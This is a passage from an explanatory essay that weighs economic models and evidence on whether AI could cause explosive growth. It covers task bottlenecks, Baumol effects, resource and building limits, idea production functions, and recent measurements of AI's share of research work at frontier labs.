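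In an exchange with Imas, Trammell objected to using the spending of today's billionaires to predict what everyone will buy once they are equally rich. The spending of a rich person in medieval England, with 40 times the average income, would have been a poor guide to how an American spends $40,000 in 2026, because most of what the American buys didn't exist then.

Trammell's essay is about the labour share, and not all of his reasons support the claim about growth. He lists other things that could stay scarce and take a growing share of spending, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. If people spent most of their money on those, workers would earn a small share of income, but real output would still grow slowly. Only the argument about new goods supports fast growth, and it depends on AI continuing to invent things that people want more of. Historical evidence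 supports this argument, but nobody has seen how people spend when the supply of goods doubles every few years.

### Who would buy the output

If machines do all the work, people may have no money to spend. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario by James van Geelen and Alap Shah in which AI destroys the incomes of well-paid office workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, former professionals take gig work and push down wages there, the mortgage market suffers, and American share prices fall by 38 percent. Output keeps rising in the official figures, but this "Ghost GDP", as van Geelen and Shah call it, "never circulates through the real economy". They presented this as a scenario, not a prediction, but millions of people viewed it, and shares in several large technology and financial companies reportedly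 fell in response.

The Economist answered with an article titled *A viral research note on AI gets its economics wrong*, and the Financial Times also published a critical piece. The idea of "Ghost GDP" is flawed because all output is also somebody's income. When a company sells $100 of goods, all of that money goes to workers, suppliers, lenders, tax authorities or owners. If AI lets the company do without workers, more of the income goes to the owners, but it doesn't vanish.

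Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then double output to 200, while wages fall to 20 and owners receive 180. Workers can now buy much less, so owners have to buy nearly everything. If they don't want that many dinners or holidays, they can buy more machines, as the argument for fast growth requires. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could raise the investment rate by shifting income to people who save more of it, and in their model a higher investment rate means faster growth.

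A crash is still possible. If owners held on to their money instead of spending or investing it, companies could not sell what they made and would cut production. Workers who lost their jobs might also default on loans that banks had considered safe. Output would then fall in the official figures too, as it does in an ordinary recession, though the cause would be unusual. Central banks can fight recessions by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more, though neither has always acted quickly enough.

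Investment can't replace consumption forever either, since investors build machines only if they expect someone to buy what those machines eventually help to make. If the owners' wants ran out, growth would depend on getting income to people who still wanted more. In the example, a government could tax the owners 40 and give it to the workers. That would return the workers to their old income of 60 and still leave the owners with 140, three and a half times as much as before.

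## Tasks and resources that could hold growth back

The fast growth in these models depends on machines doing every job and on nothing else running short. If a few necessary tasks stay slow, or if the supply of power stations and building land doesn't keep up, output may grow much more slowly than the number of machines.

Something like this has already happened with computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an office worker's desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The worker is not 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

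### When machines do half the work

If making a product takes many equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on each task. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. The scarcest tasks therefore affect output most, whereas with an ordinary average, extra work on one task would fully make up for a shortage on another.

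At first, people do one unit of work on every task. Then machines take over half the tasks, while the people doing the other half carry on as before.

| Work done on each task in the machines' half | Output | Share of spending on the people's half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| unlimited | 2 | 100% |

Doubling the machines' work raises output by a third. Going from 100 times as much work to an infinite amount raises output by 1 percent. By then the machines' work is so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the tasks that people still do.

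The workers whose tasks the machines took over could also move to the other half of the tasks, which would double the work done there and raise the limit on output from 2 to 4. With machines doing nine tenths of the tasks, the limit would be 10 if the displaced workers stayed idle and 100 if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

In general, if people still do a fraction f of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, output can rise at most by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) when displaced workers stay idle, and (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) when they move. The elasticity matters enormously:

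| Elasticity | Half automated, workers idle | Half automated, workers move | Nine tenths automated, workers idle | Nine tenths automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. With that value, they calculate that unlimited productivity in all tasks now done by software, about 2 percent of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth. Both calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle, which seems too pessimistic for a change on that scale.

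Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a higher elasticity, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, and say that only a value below about one third would prevent very large gains. But those estimates measure how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms that run short of workers can also respond by automating more tasks. That is a good argument for a value below the published range, though it doesn't show how far below.

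### From a ceiling to a growth rate

These figures are upper limits on the level of output and don't determine how fast it grows. A 100-fold rise in output means growth of 26 percent a year if it takes 20 years and 6 percent a year if it takes 80.

To match history's total in ten years, output would have to grow by 24 percent a year, reaching about 8.6 times today's level. (Musk forecasts a tenfold rise.) With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks could raise output at most fourfold. To reach the required level within the ten years, AI would have to take over about two-thirds of the work people now do if every displaced worker found another task, and 88 percent if none did. With an elasticity of 0.3, the two figures are 78 percent and more than 99 percent.

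Even these figures overstate AI's potential effect, because they assume an unlimited amount of machine work. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times as much work as people now do, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Partial automation can still produce a short period of fast growth. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) cites a finding from GATE, Epoch AI's simulation, that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario of a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. In the example with equal tasks, automating 30 percent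 of them could at most double output, so growth of 20 percent a year could last for less than four years unless AI took over more tasks.

### Spending moves to what stays slow

Economists call this shift in spending a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s in work that began with the performing arts. An orchestra needs as many players for a symphony as it did a century ago, but must pay them enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so tickets become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

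Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for Baumol effects in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of spending. This slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, because its prices fell steadily while its share of spending rose.

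Jones and Tonetti looked instead at the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity below one would produce this decline. The decline may already be reversing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) finds that information-processing equipment, as a share of all business equipment, has risen back to its level in the early 2000s.

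In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman said that computers had a disappointing record because they could do so few tasks. Early computers replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. The world then used billions of times as much arithmetic, but most of it was worth very little because nothing else had kept pace. He estimated that each doubling of computing power has brought the industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, and he expects that to rise to a full doubling or more as AI learns to do most jobs.

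Jones and Tonetti's history of American automation partly supports him. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would have been lost. So growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at old ones. The claim therefore depends on how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks.

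### Steady automation with steady growth

People have been automating work for two centuries without growth speeding up for long. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model to explain how this could happen. Charles Jones and Tonetti build on that model.

In a simple version, K machines share the automated tasks equally and L workers share the rest, a fraction f of the total. Each automated task gets K ÷ (1 − f) units of machine work, and each remaining task gets L ÷ f units of human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the harmonic mean gives:

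**Output = 1 ÷ [(1 − f)² ÷ K + f² ÷ L]**

Suppose machines already do most tasks and take over 1 percent of the remaining ones each year. Then f falls by 1 percent a year, and f² falls by 2 percent. If the number of machines also grows by 2 percent a year, both terms in the brackets shrink by about 2 percent, so output grows by 2 percent. The two terms stay in proportion, so workers and the owners of machines keep the same shares of income. Growth can therefore stay as steady as it has been in the United States while automation continues indefinitely.

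The result depends on machines taking over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks. If they instead took over another tenth of the *original* tasks every year, and machine work was practically unlimited, output would grow by 23 percent in the first year, 56 percent in the sixth and 300 percent in the ninth. Automating the last tasks adds the most because by then they hold back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that if full automation is possible, explosive growth is hard to avoid near the end of the process, unless the last tasks take many decades to automate.

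Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year since 1950. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 24 percent a year would require automating about 10 percent a year, six times the estimated historical rate. The estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their finding that machines improve much faster than people nearly disappears for the economy as a whole.

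They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. A world economy on that faster path would match history's total output in the mid-2040s, only a few years earlier than with steady growth of 3 percent.

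Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies to a version in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The writer expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and so expects at least 30 percent by then. The objection has some merit, because the faster simulation extends the past record of one industry, which includes no machine that could learn a new job by itself.

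Cunningham cites a 2025 paper by Wiseman that falls between these positions. It estimates that annual growth would be 3 to 9 percentage points higher for 20 years after significant automation by AI. If ordinary growth is 3 percent, the economy would grow 6 to 12 percent a year, and the world would match history's output in 14 to 19 years. At the top of the range, AI's own contribution would exceed history's total after about 18 years. Cunningham notes that the estimate assumes AI takes over tasks slowly, so it doesn't describe an economy in which AGI already exists.

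### O-rings

In some work, one bad step ruins everything. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 1993, Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring.

In this theory, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a dish takes ten steps and a cook gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the dish comes out right about 60 percent of the time. If one step goes right only half the time, perfecting the other nine can't raise the success rate above 50 percent. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code partly works. AI that does most of a job well may therefore be worth much less than most of a worker's wage.

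Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better, which raises the value of the whole product. Wages may then rise, as long as some tasks remain for the worker. Automating tasks one at a time may also make no sense. A haulage company, for instance, might save little with a self-driving lorry if somebody still had to ride along to unload it. Adoption could therefore be slow for years, then sudden once AI can do the whole job.

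### If AI can do every task

In response to all these models, Cunningham argues that a task only people can do is a sign that AGI has not arrived. He wants to know how sure Jones, Gans and the others are that AGI is decades away.

He is right by definition, and Jones and Tonetti would probably agree, since growth in their model explodes once machines can do everything. The dispute is about timing. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building, for at least several decades. Automating much of that work would require capable robots as well as intelligence.

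The very last tasks may matter less than this suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent to people forever. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the last tasks always take a long time to automate, yet growth still becomes explosive as machines accumulate. Growth over the next ten years depends mainly on whether AI can take over most work quickly.

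### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six economic statistics that should change before any explosion in growth. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year, and reasoned that it could happen only if machines that process information could easily replace other inputs.

In his example, the number of workers stays constant, machines become 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for about 70 years and then shoots up. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that innovation never speeds up. Growth rises only because the fast-improving machines make up more and more of the economy.

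The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has revived three of the six tests and updates them monthly. The table compares Nordhaus's results, which use data up to about 2015, with Stanford's as of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between machines and labour above one | ambiguous | not used |
| Productivity growth speeding up | no | neutral |
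| Owners of capital receiving a rising share of income | yes | strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | no | not used |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | yes | mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | no | not used |

Nordhaus estimated when the two positive trends would reach the levels at which growth explodes in his model. Capital's share of income, then rising by about half a percentage point a year, would reach that level around 2100. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and published a version of the paper in 2021.

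Stanford uses 12 indicators and finds strong evidence in two, mild evidence in four and nothing unusual in six, including output growth. "Strong" means only that an indicator is higher than 95 percent of the values simulated from its record up to 2019. Capital's share of income was rising long before today's AI, so its score is weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy.

Productivity figures are also hard to interpret. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that output per hour rises when firms cut surplus staff after a downturn, even without new technology.

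These tests would detect a gradual approach to explosive growth. They are much worse at ruling out a sudden one, because Nordhaus extended past trends in straight lines, and AI that could replace most workers would break those trends. Still, output and productivity show no sign of explosive growth yet, which should trouble someone who expects it within two or three years.

### Energy, land and minerals

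AI that could do every job would still need electricity and space for its factories. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely say how large the economy could get, or how fast it could grow, before reaching those limits, and they made rough estimates of their own.

The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy use and built-up land had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out and a thousandfold before the sunlight did. At 24 percent growth a year, that would take about 20 and 32 years respectively. Nobody would want to build on all the habitable land, but a tenfold rise would leave most of it free.

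Shulman's estimates are more generous. He suggests that capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight would supply a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 AI workers that each used as little power as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that each used as much as a human body. All that energy would end up as heat, and he thinks the hardest limit to get around would be how fast the Earth can radiate it into space, though industry could eventually move off the planet.

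Production can also use fewer resources for the same output. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen about 10-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Houses and lorries cannot improve nearly as much. Minerals are harder to assess. Cunningham and Nordhaus both mention them as a possible limit, but neither gives a quantity.

A scarce resource can slow growth long before it runs out, because each new machine has less of it to work with. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling everything people can build raised output by at least 60 percent. Their calculation assumes that extra research keeps improving technology at the rate it has in the past. They think land and energy are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but accept that these constraints might end it early.

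### Time to build

Over ten years, building speed limits growth more than the total supply of land or sunlight does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists point out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

If the world's buildings and machines are worth three years of output and 5 percent of them wear out each year, increasing them by 24 percent a year would require investing 87 percent of output, leaving people very little to live on. The economy could grow that fast only if it first got much more output from the buildings and machines it already had, perhaps by having robots run factories through the night. If that doubled output, the share that had to be invested would fall to about 44 percent, which is still very high.

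Delays also force investors to guess future demand. If the economy grows 3 percent a year, a power station that takes five years to build would open in an economy 16 percent larger. At 26 percent a year, the economy would be more than three times as large, so companies would have to start building for demand that did not yet exist. If they guessed too low, a shortage of electricity would hold back growth.

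Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, whose economy grew about 10 percent a year for a sustained period and about 15 percent at its fastest. They argue that explosive growth would need only double that peak rate, and that AI would help with the building. Shulman adds that a larger workforce of robots can build more things at once, just as eight billion people build far more than a few million did. Both points make fast building more plausible once there are plenty of robots, but they help less with the first few years, when people would have to build most of the robots and factories with existing equipment.

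### Permits and laws

Governments can also create bottlenecks. Shulman notes that in New York and San Francisco, homes sell for several times what they cost to build because the law forbids so much construction. He expects less resistance where profits are higher, and points to how quickly China and Dubai have built whole cities.

Other rules could limit what AI may do. In a study that Cunningham summarises in his 2025 review, IMF economists estimated that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30 percent. But those gains were only about 1 percent over five years, so the study offers little evidence about AI that could do most jobs.

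Cunningham replies that if AI could double output every year, rules that prevented this would hold the economy further below its potential each year, and people would have ever stronger reasons to evade them. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a precedent from the Industrial Revolution, when England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, workers often left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and plans. The government eventually repealed the bans.

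That precedent is weaker than it looks, because England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners while its own factories used it freely. A rule that only a human judge may pass sentence, or that a doctor must approve each treatment, is much easier to enforce because the work happens in the open. Such rules could limit growth even if they covered only part of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people must keep doing a quarter of all tasks, perhaps because nobody trusts AI to do them unsupervised, and the elasticity is one third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, just short of the 8.6-fold rise needed to match history's total within ten years.

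## Whether AI research can speed up technical progress

A law that keeps people in a quarter of all jobs limits how much machines can add to output with today's methods. AI could also speed up growth by discovering better methods, which would raise that limit because every person and every machine would produce more. This might begin before robots are common, since much research is done at a desk.

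### How research turns into growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates technical progress to the effort people put into it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow once AI matches human researchers, uses the standard form:

**growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)**

A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy means TFP. S is research effort, usually counted in researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

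The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make technology improve twice as fast. It is probably lower, because people in a larger field duplicate more of each other's work. With the paper's value of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68 percent.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research gets as technology advances. At the paper's value of 2.4, a doubling of technology would cut its growth rate by 81 percent if the number of researchers stayed the same, because earlier researchers would already have made the easier discoveries.

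Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. Then S^λ grows at λ × n, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times technology's own growth rate. Growth is steady only when these cancel out, which gives:

**long-run growth of technology = λ × n ÷ β**

When research effort grows 4 percent a year, close to the American average between 1930 and 2015, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. If technology grew faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than the number of researchers, and growth would fall back. Companies also build more machines as technology improves, which raises growth in output per person to about 1.9 percent, close to the actual U.S. rate of 2 percent.

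A one-off increase in the number of researchers advances technology much less than faster growth in their number. If the number doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 4 percent a year, technology would at first grow by 2.1 percent a year, but its growth would sink back to 1.25 percent. Technology would end up about 24 percent more advanced than it would otherwise be.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates a probability of about 75 percent that models of this kind explain the steady growth of the past century. The models also imply that growth will slow as the world's population levels off and the number of researchers stops growing. If they are right, 3 percent is too high a baseline for growth without AI.

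### What it means that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for a large β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work a value of about 0.32 for λ ÷ β across the American economy. At that value, when the growth rate of research effort rises by 1 percentage point, the growth rate of technology eventually rises by about a third of a point.

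American research effort grew about 36-fold between 1930 and 2015, but growth didn't rise. Cunningham points out that the evidence shows a ratio of technology growth to research effort growth that is low but not falling. So if AI made research effort grow far faster, technology would grow far faster too.

Cunningham calculates that if research labour grew by 100 percent a year instead of 5 percent, TFP would grow 20 times as fast. That is somewhat too high. Because growth compounds, doubling every year is a continuous rate of 69 percent, which is about 14 times the continuous rate for 5 percent. The speed-up would also take years to arrive. The table starts from TFP growth of 1.25 percent and assumes that all research effort suddenly begins to double every year.

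| Years from the start | Research effort compared with the start | Annual growth in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22% |
| Long run | still doubling | 24% |

If the whole world followed this path, with population growing by 1 percent a year and machines and buildings keeping pace with technology, it would match the total output of human history in about 12 years. At a steady 3 percent growth rate, that would take 24 years. The estimate leaves out any gain from machines taking over ordinary jobs. But it also makes the optimistic assumption that the world's entire research effort, in medicine and farming as well as software, doubles in the first year.

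*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total factor productivity would rise roughly 50-fold if the effective number of researchers grew about fivefold a year for a decade after AI's research effort equalled humanity's. At the ordinary pace, that rise would take more than 300 years.

### When better technology does more research

In these calculations something outside the equation decides how fast research effort grows. If AI does the research, technology itself can increase the effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models this by setting research effort equal to C × A. C is the computing power available for AI research, and A now means the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a given computer can do. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of S gives:

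**growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)**

Suppose computing power stays fixed. If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds researchers faster than it uses up easy ideas, so progress keeps accelerating. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows, even though AI is improving itself.

| β, with λ at 0.75 | Change in A's growth rate when A doubles |
|---|---|
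| 0.5 | rises 19% |
| 0.75 | none |
| 1 | falls 16% |
| 2.4 | falls 68% |

The last row uses the value for the whole economy, which falls far short of the condition. AI software is a much younger field and may have more easy ideas left, though researchers have already used some of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples, removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Researchers can make each of those gains only once, but nobody knows how many others remain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says researchers still need to estimate the acceleration condition in a model that includes feedback from the wider economy.

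The equation may also understate what AI could achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls its result a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Real AI researchers would presumably work on increasing both their number and their intelligence.

The condition for accelerating growth is easier to meet in the wider economy, which can use its output to buy more computing power and machines. Suppose that doubling everything people can build multiplies output by 2 to the power of b. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if λ ÷ β + b is greater than 1. With λ ÷ β at 0.32, b has to exceed only 0.68, which corresponds to the 60 percent rise in output mentioned earlier. If machines can do every job, b should be close to 1. So Bloom and colleagues' finding doesn't rule out explosive growth once AI can replace workers generally. But this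 loop requires factories and power stations, which take years to build, while the software loop can run on existing computers.

All of this assumes that research effort is the main driver of technology. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that institutions such as law and property rights may matter more, in which case adding many more researchers would achieve less.

### How much research AI does now

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on AI's part in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose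 from 13 to 35 percent.

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

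The researchers find the agents useful. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If they judged this by output, they think agents make the remaining 60 percent of the team about two-thirds more productive. But they complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

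Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's entire research and development AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of that work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

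IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's involvement in its work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work was rated at or above the level of collaboration with AI, and none was rated fully autonomous.

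The share of tasks that AI "leads" rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but the work didn't necessarily get much faster. AI leads a task when it does more than half of it, so going from a little under half of many tasks to a little over half can raise the share sharply while speeding up the work only slightly. The figures also need an outside check because they are Claude's ratings of Claude.

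### Whether AI progress has already sped up

An outside assessment came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. They compared scores on a combined index of benchmarks since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

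The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. It also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test and may be the easiest to improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

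Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research work. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI helps with the research but doesn't by itself supply more chips or data. He argues that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

Estimates of how much more it takes differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to become five times faster for AI progress to double. Anthropic had suggested a figure closer to 40. If AI progress follows the idea equation with computing power fixed, five times implies a λ of about 0.43, and 40 times a λ of about 0.19. A smaller λ is less likely to exceed β, so AI research is less likely to run away if Anthropic's figure is right.

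Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, takes the acceleration very seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if it compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. When AI first takes over a large part of research, effort jumps and progress speeds up whatever the value of β. If computing power stays the same, progress then keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. A single year of doubled progress is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound.

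Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make AI look far more capable at research than it is. In his comparison, extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time at 33 times the length shown by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that shown by Google's. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will do a year's research on its own by 2027. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because agents that can complete only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time.

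### Waiting for experiments

In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated AI and explosive growth in the magazine *Asterisk*. According to Cunningham's summary, Clancy expected people to automate tasks slowly, and experiments and regulation to delay the rest. Besiroglu set out the opposing case in his review with Erdil.

Clancy's expectation of slow automation looks weaker now, at least for research on AI itself, but his point about experiments has held up better. Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion and Charles Jones on the earlier model of automation, made a similar argument in a 2025 paper on AI in research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, if some steps of the research process are hard to improve, they limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

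Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months for each result, four for planning and analysis and eight for running the experiment. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times faster, the laboratory gets 43 percent more results a year. If AI does them instantly, the laboratory gets 50 percent more, and any further gain has to come from shortening the experiment.

This example understates AI's potential a little, because AI could also choose better experiments, so that fewer of them fail. A laboratory with enough money and space could run many at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI systems could also reanalyze data that people have already collected. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks in research, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough. But running experiments in parallel doesn't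 shorten any one of them. If a drug takes two years to design and seven to test on patients, instant design cuts the total from nine years to seven. A regulator could accept weaker evidence, but AI can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Experiments in AI research are mostly training runs, which need computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, dated 6 September, says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

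Saving researchers' time has a limited effect on growth even when experiments don't hold them up. If AI did seven hours of every researcher's 40-hour week and they spent the saved time on more research, they would get about 21 percent more done. By the idea equation, TFP growth would at first rise from 1.25 percent to about 1.44 percent. The effect on growth would then fade, leaving technology about 6 percent more advanced in the long run than it would otherwise have been. Growth would stay higher only if AI saved more time each year than the year before.

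Checking results also takes effort. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Errors occur even in mathematics, which should be an easy case because a computer can check a formal proof. When OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A mistaken claim about a new alloy or medicine would take much longer to find.

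### From better AI to a richer world

A permanent doubling in the pace of AI progress would not double GDP growth. Korinek and McKelvey put AI's own output at about $250 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of world output. If faster research made the quantity of AI work rise ninefold every year instead of threefold, and AI's share of spending stayed at that level, chained world output would grow only about 0.2 percentage points faster.

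Any larger effect has to come through other industries. AI could do their research, as in the table where all research effort doubles every year, but chemists, doctors and engineers would still have to test what it proposed. Better AI software could also make machine workers cheaper, which raises growth directly in economic models where machines replace people. That would help most with office work, where a machine worker is almost entirely software. A bricklaying robot also needs motors, a battery and a factory to build it, and a breakthrough in training language models won't make those cheaper until someone uses the improved models to design better versions.

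## What AI has added to output so far, and how fast it spreads

Chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, so economists can now look for AI's effects in ordinary records of work and output. Before much of this data existed, they estimated those effects by adding up the tasks that AI might do.

### Adding up tasks

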